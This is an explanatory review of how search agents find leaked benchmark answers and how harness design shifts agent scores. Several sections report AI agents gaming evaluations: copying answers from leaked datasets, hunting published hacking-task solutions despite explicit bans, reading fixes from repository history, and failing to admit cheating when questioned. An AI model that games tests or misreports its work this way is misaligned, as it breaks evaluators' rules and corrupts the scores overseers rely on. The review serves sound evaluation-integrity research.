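Researchers share many benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for datasets and models. A dataset's owner can restrict access, but anyone who has access can upload an open copy. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI measured how often search agents found such copies. They ran three Perplexity agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, and on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. They logged every source the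 agents retrieved and used a simple text match to flag each question for which the sources included a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark.

The table shows the percentage of questions flagged.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36 | 1.20 | 2.34 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36 | 0.99 | 4.15 |

Han and colleagues report that agents found a copy of the benchmark with its answers for about 3% of questions, a figure that best fits Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). On that benchmark, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on the flagged questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research was about 20 points more accurate. In one run, the agent compared its own answer with the one in the copy and submitted the one in the copy.

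The flagged questions might also have been easier, so the team ran them again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. This is much better evidence than the first comparison because both runs used the same questions. On GPQA, the two methods gave different results. The agents did no better on flagged questions than on others, but Sonar Deep Research did worse on the flagged ones when it couldn't access the copies.

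The effect on a whole benchmark is small. Even if the 15% means percentage points, losing 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers an HLE score by about half a point, which is less than the score's standard error. That could change which model ranks first when scores are close, but not much else. Han and colleagues are more concerned that testers can no longer assume a correct answer came from the model's own work.

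Agents may also find answers on sites other than Hugging Face. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell when the team restricted the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Some of the drop may come from losing access to later copies and discussions of the questions, and some from losing useful new pages unrelated to the test.

These findings all come from Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. The team also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link, perhaps because their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Two equally capable models could therefore have had different amounts of contamination only because they used different search tools.

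### From a suspicious address to the answer itself

A match with Hugging Face misses copies on other sites, and it doesn't prove that the agent saw the answer, since a dataset may keep questions and answers in separate places. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of leakage:

- Metadata leakage means that the search results include an address connected with the benchmark or with a site likely to host its questions. The agent may never open the page.
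- Question-context leakage means that a page the agent reads contains the wording of the question, or the passage from which somebody wrote it, without the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage means that the page contains both the question and its correct answer.

A program finds the first level by matching patterns in web addresses. For the second, it finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's length. A language model judges whether the page also contains the answer.

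The main experiments tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose steps are all visible, on six sets of medical questions. Medicine is an extreme case because exam questions circulate on revision sites and forums, often for years before researchers turn them into a benchmark. The first two percentages below are shares of the questions, calculated from the published counts, and the last two columns give the agent's accuracy.

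| Benchmark | Questions | Any leakage (%) | Answer found (%) | Accuracy without search (%) | Accuracy with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 74.5 | 24.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| HLE, medical part | 149 | 48.3 | 2.0 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 28.5 | 40.6 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 31.9 | 3.0 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 31.5 | 2.7 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 29.8 | 7.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |

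Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. This matches the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 HLE questions (24.8%) and on the 77 with no leakage (20.8%). The estimate is shaky because accuracy on just 77 questions has a standard error of more than 4 points. The agent also found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most 2 points of the gap.

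The comparison also assumes that questions with and without leakage are equally hard. On MedMCQA, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, yet it scored higher on the questions without leakage (90.2%) than overall (87.3%). This is probably because the agent searched longer on hard questions and so found more leaks, not because leaked answers lowered its score.

Comparing two groups of MedMCQA questions gives a better estimate of how much leaked answers raised the agent's score. The agent got about 95% right when the answer leaked and 84% right when only metadata leaked. If it would have got 84% of the first group right without the leaked answers, they added between 2 and 3 points to its total. Search added 15 points in all, so most of the gain must have another source. This is even clearer on MedXpertQA, where search added 12 points and the agent found fewer than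 1% of the answers.

Some agents may find published answers far more often than others. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions checked, while Tongyi Deep Research did so for 2.7% of the full set. A contamination rate therefore depends on the agent and its search engine as well as the benchmark, so a tester can't assume that a rate from someone else's experiment applies to their own.

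### Eleven answers on BrowseComp

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp score of Claude Opus 4.6. A better detector had flagged 11 of the 1,266 questions, and the earlier check had passed all 11. In some of these cases, the model had recognised the test and obtained the test's answers.

Anthropic extended its list of blocked sites and ran the 11 questions again, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model. The model answered eight of them correctly without the leaks, so the score for several copies working together fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent run, the new detector flagged three more questions. Anthropic marked them wrong without repeating them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

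If Anthropic had also marked the 11 answers wrong, the first score would have fallen to about 85.9%, and the model would have lost credit for eight questions it could answer without a leaked answer. But leaks seem to turn up most often on questions a model finds hard, as on MedMCQA. In the same correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic flagged 11 questions in the multi-agent run, and the model got only five of them right on the second attempt, compared with about 82% of the whole test.

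### A hacking test with published solutions

Cybench consists of tasks from real hacking competitions. In each task, the agent must break into a program or decode some data to find a secret string, called the flag. Participants often publish their solutions after a competition, so an agent with web access may be able to read them.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 models from seven developers on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks. All models used the same harness, with web search, page fetching, a command line and Python, and had up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps per task. Each model tried each task three times, each time with a different set of instructions. The first set didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the solution. The third listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them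 would mean automatic failure.

This produced 1,518 trajectories. A language model read each one, a program searched it for suspicious patterns, and a person settled the cases where the two still disagreed. The analysis leaves out 23 trajectories from one model, which mostly stopped without doing anything under the second set of instructions.

| Instructions | Tried to cheat (%) | Passed (%) | Passed without cheating (%) |
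|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0 | 41.5 | 26.1 |
| Told not to cheat | 18.6 | 42.2 | 36.0 |
| Told that cheating means failure | 8.5 | 36.6 | 34.4 |

With no instructions, 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once, and 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the score from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute this whole 15-point gap to cheating, which accurately describes the trajectories but overestimates how much cheating inflated the score. When the instructions ruled out cheating, the models solved 34% to 36% of the tasks honestly, so many of the tasks on which they had looked for a solution were within their reach anyway.

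A little algebra helps here. Let S be the share of tasks a model passes cleanly and C the share it passes after cheating. If it could have solved a fraction r of the second group without help, its real ability is roughly

A = S + rC

The ordinary pass rate corresponds to r = 1, and scoring every flagged run as zero corresponds to r = 0. In the audit, S was 26.1 and C was 15.4, so an honest score of 34% to 36% implies an r of about 0.5 to 0.65. For Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the eight correct answers out of 11 suggest an r of about 0.73. These figures are rough, especially for the audit, where some of the improvement may come from runs in which a model had looked for the solution, failed to find it and run out of time.

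The choice matters a good deal when comparing models. The table shows how many of the 23 tasks some models passed, with clean passes in brackets.

| Model | No mention of cheating | Told not to cheat | Told that cheating means failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 (9) | 13 (12) | 9 (9) |
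| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |

With no instructions against cheating, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each passed ten tasks. If cheated passes count as zero, Gemini leads nine to two. Under the strictest instructions, the two were close again, at nine and seven. Claude Opus 4.8 had even less need to look up answers. It cheated on 11 of its 19 passes when given no instructions against it, but when told not to cheat, it passed 20 tasks cleanly.

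Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that differences of up to four tasks could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 20 to 14 under the harshest warning is a little larger than that. The threat of automatic failure might discourage some legitimate attempts too, but one run of one model is weak evidence for this.

The instructions had almost no downside and removed most of the cheating, so there is little reason to leave them out. However, eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strictest version, and in seven trajectories the model's written reasoning mentioned the rule before the model broke it. Web lookups became much rarer, but attempts to find the answer in the test's own files did not.

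### Why did NIST find so little?

Earlier checks had suggested that the problem was small. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched CAISI's old test logs. They found that agents had passed by looking up solutions in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench and 0.1% of the logs for SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real open-source software.

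The audit's 37% is a share of passes, whereas the NIST figures are shares of all runs. The audit's 78 cheated passes are 15.4% of its 506 runs without instructions, which is still about 50 times the NIST rate.

Several differences between the two probably contributed. The NIST logs came largely from older models, and CAISI found successful Cybench lookups only for OpenAI's o3 and, more often, GPT-5. Those agents reached the web through the command line and Python, while the agents in the audit had a search tool. NIST also counted only successful lookups that a person had confirmed. The audit counts a pass as cheated if the model searched for the solution to that task, even if the search returned nothing useful, so its count is higher than the number of passes that depended on cheating.

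The two results also conflict less once failed attempts are included. CAISI found that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so. For example, every model in its Cybench logs tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute has since found that every model it tested tried to cheat on its own hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In the audit, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat on 56.5% of tasks without instructions, 30.4% with the standard instructions and 8.7% with the strictest. The tasks differ, but such a wide range for one model suggests that its "cheating rate" depends heavily on the test's rules and tools.

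### Answers left inside the sandbox

Blocking web access doesn't stop an agent from finding an answer that is already on the computer. Many programming benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, use bugs that somebody has since fixed. Programmers keep their code in a repository, which records every change. Each task gives the agent the code as it was before the fix, but if the tester copies the whole repository into the sandbox, its history may include the fix.

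In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered that agents were finding information about later changes in the repository's history. In its own logs, CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 look at later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a much higher estimate from Datacurve, the company that made the programming benchmark DeepSWE. Datacurve attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind as SWE-bench Verified, to use of the repository's history.

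Testers can also leave answers in the sandbox by accident. CAISI found that agents could read a settings file containing the flag for a Cybench task. Such leaks are easier to fix than leaks on the web because the tester controls the sandbox. Once someone notices the leak, removing the history or the file fixes it for every later run.

### When looking something up is part of the job

In the audit's first condition, the models had a search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. It's debatable whether "cheating" is the right word for looking them up, since a person given a puzzle, a web browser and no rules might well do the same. NIST deliberately applies the term to more than broken rules. Hamin and Edelman count any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester set it up. By this definition, a lookup can spoil a measurement even if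 the agent did nothing wrong.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AISI, defines cheating as any action that is outside the scope of the task or forbidden by the rules, which is closer to ordinary use of the word. This definition suits questions about how a model behaves, such as whether it respects limits, but the NIST definition is more useful for judging whether a score is valid.

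CAISI identifies legitimate lookups by asking whether the information would be available in the situation that the test imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can read the documentation but not a fix that doesn't exist yet. A security tester examining a customer's system can look up general techniques but won't find a published walkthrough for that system. The audit likewise doesn't count searches for techniques or documentation as cheating.

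CAISI found in its logs that agents mostly used the internet to install software. They also read manuals and, for cryptography tasks, consulted a public database of factorised numbers. Banning all lookups would have penalised ordinary good practice.

In some cases, it is hard to separate legitimate research from looking up the answer. If a company runs an old version of a library, a sensible programmer checks whether a newer version has already fixed the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, the same check reveals the answer, because the newer version contains the fix the agent is supposed to write. The medical benchmarks have a similar problem. A doctor who searches for a patient's symptoms may find a published case that closely resembles the patient's, but an agent that searches for the text of an exam question may find a revision site with the same imaginary patient and the correct option marked.

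Unclear rules make this worse. CAISI once told models not to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw, although it considered downloading the affected program's source code reasonable. A cautious model would have obeyed and done worse than one that ignored the rule. The new instructions allow models to download the source code but forbid them from looking up published analyses of the flaw. After CAISI clarified its instructions in this way, the tool that checks trajectories also raised fewer false alarms.

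### Blocklists and trajectory review

A blocklist stops the agent from opening certain sites. It takes little effort, works the same way for every model and prevents contamination before it affects an answer. But the tester must know which sites to block. Han and colleagues could block Hugging Face easily, but papers, blogs and forums also reproduce test questions, and new copies appear after every popular release. Broad blocking may also keep the agent from documentation it needs, because a site that hosts copies of a test may host that documentation too.

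The blocklist must also cover every route to the web. Anthropic applies its blocklist for HLE to both the search tool and the page-fetching tool. An agent with a command line may have a third route, so CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests limiting the sandbox's network connection.

Reading the trajectories catches leaks that the blocklist missed. There are often thousands, too many to read by hand, so testers usually have a language model flag suspicious ones for a person to check. For HLE, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every trajectory of Claude Opus 4.6, checked the flagged ones by hand, and scored the confirmed cases as incorrect.

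Such detectors miss some cases. On Medbullets, the detector for explicit answers found 83.3% of the cases people had identified. The language model in the cybersecurity audit missed signs of cheating in trajectories of more than 100 messages, so the team added the pattern search. When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, the models didn't reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, so a reviewer has to check the actions themselves.

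A detector can also flag clean runs, and these false alarms matter most when contamination is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs are contaminated. A detector that finds eight of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990 will flag about 28 runs, 20 of which are clean. If the tester marks all 28 wrong without checking, a model that had answered them correctly loses 2.8 percentage points, 2 of them unfairly. Models that search a lot are likely to lose more points this way than models that search little.

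Metadata leakage is counted whenever a suspicious web address appears in the search results, which can greatly overstate how often an agent finds the answers. On MedXpertQA, such an address appeared for 41% of the questions, but the agent found the answer online for fewer than 1%. The address may reflect the search engine more than the agent's behavior, so it's a reasonable way to choose trajectories for closer reading but a poor reason to deduct marks.

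CAISI reduced false alarms on hacking tasks by giving its reviewing models the intended solution. Without it, they had trouble telling an unusual but legitimate route from a shortcut. CAISI says it also has several reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and its results include only detections that average at least 5. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

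### What should a flagged run score?

After confirming that a run is contaminated, a tester can mark it wrong, drop it or repeat it. The choice affects the score. In the audit's runs without instructions, counting every pass gives 41.5%, marking cheated passes wrong gives 26.1%, and dropping all runs with any attempt to cheat, including the failed ones, gives 38.9%.

Marking a task wrong whenever the agent looked up the answer is simple and removes any benefit from cheating. This makes sense when the instructions clearly forbade the lookup, because following them was part of the task. It's harsher when the agent came across a leaked answer in an ordinary search. The score then becomes a lower limit on the model's ability, provided that the detector caught every lookup.

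Dropping the runs in which a model found leaked answers means that each model is scored on a different set of questions. If leaks are more common on hard questions, the models that found the most leaks are also scored on an easier set.

Repeating the run with the leak blocked, as Anthropic did for its multi-agent BrowseComp scores, comes closest to measuring what the model can do by itself. This requires extra runs and introduces a small bias, because wrong answers on clean runs get no second attempt. A tester who repeats flagged runs must therefore keep the first clean result rather than repeat until one succeeds. A careful report would give the pass rate, the number of flagged runs and the score after repeats, so that readers could see how much the score depends on the method.

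### Private questions and offline sandboxes

Keeping questions private is the most direct protection against explicit answer leakage, because there is no public answer key for an agent to find. It also reduces training contamination. CTFusion, a cybersecurity benchmark that Kouremetis and colleagues discuss, goes further by using new challenges during live competitions. Its developers argue that only unreleased challenges are a durable solution.

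Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, so they have to trust the company or institute that wrote them. An agent that can search may also expose much of a question's wording by typing it into an outside search engine. Keeping a question secret doesn't hide the article it was based on, although in a test of search the agent is usually supposed to find that article.

An offline sandbox prevents web lookups. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. For hacking tasks, it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved sites, because a complete ban would take away tools that a professional would have. In October 2026, Anthropic took its evaluations off the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

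A coding task that needs no current information can run offline with little loss if the tester installs the required software in advance. A test of web search needs a stored collection of pages to run offline, and somebody still has to check that the collection contains no copy of the questions.

Readers need to know which policy a tester chose. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while other testers had been running it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either, and CAISI noticed the difference only because, while reviewing its own logs, it read trajectories that other testers had published.

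## How much does the harness change the ranking of models?

Besides web access, a tester setting up a harness chooses how error messages reach the model and whether anything checks the work before the agent submits it. Starace found gaps of up to 28 points, which show how much these choices can change one model's score.

They don't have to change the ranking, though. Write the score of model M in harness H as a sum of four parts:

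S(M, H) = μ + m + h + i

Here μ is the average over all models and harnesses, m is how far the model's own average lies above or below μ, and h is the same for the harness. The interaction, i, is what remains, because a model may do better or worse in a particular harness than the two averages suggest. When models A and B run in the same harness, μ and h cancel out:

S(A, H) − S(B, H) = (m_A − m_B) + (i_A − i_B)

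B overtakes A only if the interaction favours B by more than A's average lead.

### Three models in three harnesses

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models of similar ability. Public results suggested this. On SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when moved from that harness to Claude Code. But different teams built the public harnesses, with different budgets, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment.

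They tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with 50 steps per task and two runs of every combination. The three harnesses differed as follows:

- The minimal harness kept the conversation in order, described every tool at length, and neither retried failed tool calls nor checked the work.
- The improved harness summarised older steps, retrieved the relevant ones when needed, shortened the tool descriptions, retried after temporary faults and returned errors in a clearer format.
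- The full harness added a self-check at every step, a check of the final output, a detector for repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state when something went wrong.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the two runs.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
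| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Harness variance | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores have a mean of 58.17, so their distances from it are −5.67, −1.67 and +7.33. The squares of these distances are 32.1, 2.8 and 53.8, and their average is 29.6. Only the harness changed between the three scores, so 29.6 is the harness variance for GLM-5.1.

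Model variance is calculated the same way, along a row. In the minimal harness, the scores of 52.5, 55.0 and 52.0 have a mean of 53.17. Their distances from the mean are −0.67, +1.83 and −1.17, and the squares of those distances are 0.4, 3.4 and 1.4. The average of the squares is the model variance, 1.7.

The variance across harnesses averages 18.48 over the three models, and the variance across models averages 2.37 over the three harnesses. The headline ratio of 7.8 is the first average divided by the second. Because variance is measured in squared points, this ratio makes the difference look larger than it is in points. The typical spread is 4.3 points across harnesses and 1.5 points across models, a ratio of 2.8.

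The order of the models also changed. GPT-5.4 came first in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Comparing each of the three pairs of models across each of the three pairs of harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the two models swapped places in six of them.

### How much of this result survives?

Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they scored almost the same on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6 points). That fits their claim, which covers only models of similar ability, but it also keeps the model variance small. If they had added a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness, the model variance would have risen to about 77 and the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.25.

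Zhang and colleagues also deliberately built the harnesses to differ. Without the minimal harness, which few people would use for serious work, the ratio falls from 7.8 to about 3.3. They don't claim that 7.8 would hold elsewhere.

A high harness variance is also a poor guide to rankings, because it combines h with the interaction. In this grid, the total variance is 19.0, of which the average effect of the harnesses accounts for 16.7, the interaction for 1.8 and the average difference between the models for 0.6. All three models improved from the minimal harness to the improved one and again to the full one, so nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from changes that raised all their scores. The order of the models was unstable because their average scores were so close that even a small interaction could reverse it.

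Six reversals out of nine is the highest possible number. Any two models must finish in the same order in at least two of the three harnesses, so each pair of models can reverse in at most two of its three comparisons between harnesses. But chance alone would produce six reversals 47% of the time, and 4.5 on average, if each harness put three equally good models in random order.

Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one solved task in 200 attempts. These gaps were ties in the first run, which leaves only three clear reversals. The reversal between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 is better supported. In both runs, GPT-5.4 led by at least two points in the minimal and improved harnesses and trailed by two in the full one.

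No score changed by more than a point between the runs, so repeating the same tasks would probably give a similar table, but a different set of 100 tasks might not. If two models get different results on 20 of the 100 tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the largest gap between any two models in the same harness is 5 points.

The improvement from better harnesses is much more certain. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised every model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a harness changed the score by at most 5. The trajectories may explain the gain. Agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix, then ran out of steps or broke something else, and the full harness caught many failed edits and useless test commands before submission. Someone choosing between these three models for fixing bugs would probably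 gain more by improving a poor harness than by switching models, but the experiment doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models in general.

### Five models on GAIA

Starace tested models that were further apart and preregistered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Five models answered 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions from GAIA, three times each, in three harnesses. The first was the simple ReAct loop. In the second, the model played three roles: a planner, an actor with the tools, and a rater that could send the work back. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt.

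Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Most of the failures came from a software defect. Midway through the study, Anthropic's service began returning an error code for some page requests that the company's published software library couldn't parse. The code meant that the requested address hadn't appeared earlier in the conversation. This happened when the test framework had cleared older turns, including their web addresses, from the context. The next request then failed and the run ended. Fixing the library stopped that failure, but some runs still ended after the fetch error itself.

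The defect affected 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning harnesses. It did not affect ReAct, probably because ReAct reached the web through a different tool. The table shows Level 2 accuracy without the affected runs, followed in brackets by the accuracy when every failed run is counted as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
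| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 (69.8) | 82.4 (65.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 (62.0) | 71.0 (59.7) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 (42.6) | 24.5 (22.5) |

The gap between Opus's best and worst harness is 14 points if runs interrupted by the defect count as wrong, and 28 if they are excluded. Counting them as wrong penalizes the harness for a fault in Anthropic's software, but excluding them means assuming that Opus would have done as well on them as on the other runs. That may be too generous, because the framework clears old turns only in long runs, which are probably harder. If half of the 43 interrupted runs in Opus's best harness had been correct, the gap would have been about 22 points.

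How these runs are counted also affects the ranking. With the defective runs removed, Opus comes third in ReAct, first in the three-role harness and second in the plan-then-execute harness. With failed runs counted as wrong, it comes third in all three, which hides these differences. At Level 1, the defect instead made the ranking appear to change. Opus came first in ReAct with 83.0% but fourth, behind Sonnet, in plan-then-execute with 70.4%. Without the defective runs, it scored 83.6% in plan-then-execute, within 1.3 points of first place.

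The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser that kept its pages open between steps, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The study's largest gap, 28 points, therefore reflects both the tools and the design of the loop. The two planning harnesses can be compared without this problem because they had the same tools. Their scores differ by 26 points for Haiku, by 11 for Gemini and, with the defective runs removed, by about one for Opus, so the design of the loop can matter a great deal by itself.

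Sonnet came fourth and Haiku last in every harness at Level 2, whether or not the defective runs are counted. The order changed only among the top three models.

### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. With the defective runs removed, the three Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, so Opus, the most capable of the three, depended on the harness most. One explanation is that Opus answers most easy questions correctly in any harness, so a better harness can raise its score only on harder ones.

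The prediction failed, but that doesn't show that the opposite is true. GPT-5.5 had the highest ReAct score at Level 2 and the smallest gap, at 6 points. All five models also ran with reasoning switched off, contrary to the original plan, and people rarely run the leading models that way on hard questions.

Other studies disagree too. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, cite a comparison of ten models in which the more capable ones gained less from the harness on bug fixing but more on open-ended programming. Their own experiment used models small enough to run on a home computer (0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters) and could not settle whether more capable models gain more or less. It did show that the harness can strongly affect how often small models produce any of the required files. The share of runs that left none ranged from 6% with Mingbird, which Wang and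 Huang built themselves, to 69% with mini-swe-agent.

### Larger comparisons

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks. On its web tasks, the effect of the harness depended on the model. Claude models did better in Browser-Use, a browser automation framework, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, an agent that works from screenshots. The paper also discards one harness for customer-service tasks because its worked examples contained questions from the test.

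Changing the harness could also change models' scores a lot without changing their order. Zhang and colleagues cite the leaderboard's scores on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. When a general-purpose harness replaced SWE-agent, which is designed for programming, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22 points.

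Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested 22 combinations of model and harness on each of three sets of command-line tasks, which gave 66 scores. Five models each ran in four harnesses, and the other two combinations paired Claude with Claude Code and GPT with Codex, their developers' own harnesses. These are the percentages of tasks solved, out of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0.

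| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Claude led GPT by 8 points in OpenHands and trailed it by 30 in PI. Each model attempted each task only once, so the 8-point lead, which amounts to five tasks, could easily be chance. The 30-point deficit is more than three times its standard error, so PI fairly clearly suits GPT much better than Claude.

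The rest of the table is more stable. Kimi K3 came fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro fifth in all four harnesses, and only two of the ten pairs of models changed order. The same models changed order more often on the other two sets of tasks, where their scores were closer together. On TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general computer tasks, six of the ten pairs changed order. The gap between the best and worst models there was 4 to 15 points, depending on the harness, compared with at least 43 points on Terminal-Bench.

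The trajectories show how a harness can suit one model and not another. PI gives the model only four tools and sets no time limit on commands. GPT does well in PI because it usually sets its own time limits, which Kimi often doesn't do. In one image-editing task, Kimi's command didn't include an instruction for the image program to quit, so the program waited indefinitely for input. In PI, the command never returned and the run failed. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but that harness stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the cause, checked that the edited image already existed, and passed.

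OpenHands caused Kimi a different problem because it ends a run after several identical failed actions. This happened in 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept calling the file editor without supplying the text to insert. In openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, Kimi avoided this loop and got its best score on all three sets of tasks.

Models didn't always score highest in their own developer's harness. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three sets, but Codex didn't give GPT its highest score on any of them. A higher cost didn't bring a higher score either. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

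Scores vary most between harnesses for smaller open models that a company could run on its own hardware. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three of these models in six harnesses, running each combination once on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover | Agentless |
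|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 63 | 57 | 22 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 49 | 51 | 28 | 23 |
| Devstral-Small | 44 | 54 | 22 | 31 | 27 | 17 |

Of the three models, Qwen came first in four harnesses and last in the other two. In SWE-agent it solved 29 fewer tasks than GLM, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Devstral did best in OpenHands, whose developers helped build the model, and OpenHands was the only one of the six harnesses in which Devstral clearly beat GLM. A company that tested the models only in SWE-agent would have rejected Qwen, even though Qwen solved the most tasks in the whole experiment.

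The models also solved different tasks in different harnesses. Qwen solved 79 of the 100 tasks in at least one harness but only 5 in all six, so it often failed a task in one harness that it solved in another.

Zhao and colleagues ran AutoCodeRover and Agentless without their test-based checks, and they adjusted some limits during the experiment to stop very long runs. These limits weren't equivalent across harnesses. Part of the 44-task difference between Qwen's best and worst results may come from these settings, and a better configuration might have reduced it. The models' settings also differed, since GLM ran with reasoning and the other two did not.

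### Where the harness made little difference

The harness can have a much smaller effect when stronger models run in established coding harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares three harnesses, including Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, on seven models. Each harness was the best for two models, and two harnesses tied for best on the seventh. Four of the models attempted the larger of the paper's two task sets. Comparing each pair of harnesses on each of these models gives twelve score differences, eight of which were within 5 points.

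Other results are similar. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), two of three models had nearly the same accuracy across three harnesses. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises the HarnessTax study, in which the choice between Claude Code, Codex and PI affected the cost of seven models far more than their success.

A 5-point difference between harnesses is small compared with Zhao and colleagues' results, but it can still reverse a 3-point lead if only the trailing model benefits. The order of the top models can therefore remain uncertain even when a study finds only small harness effects.

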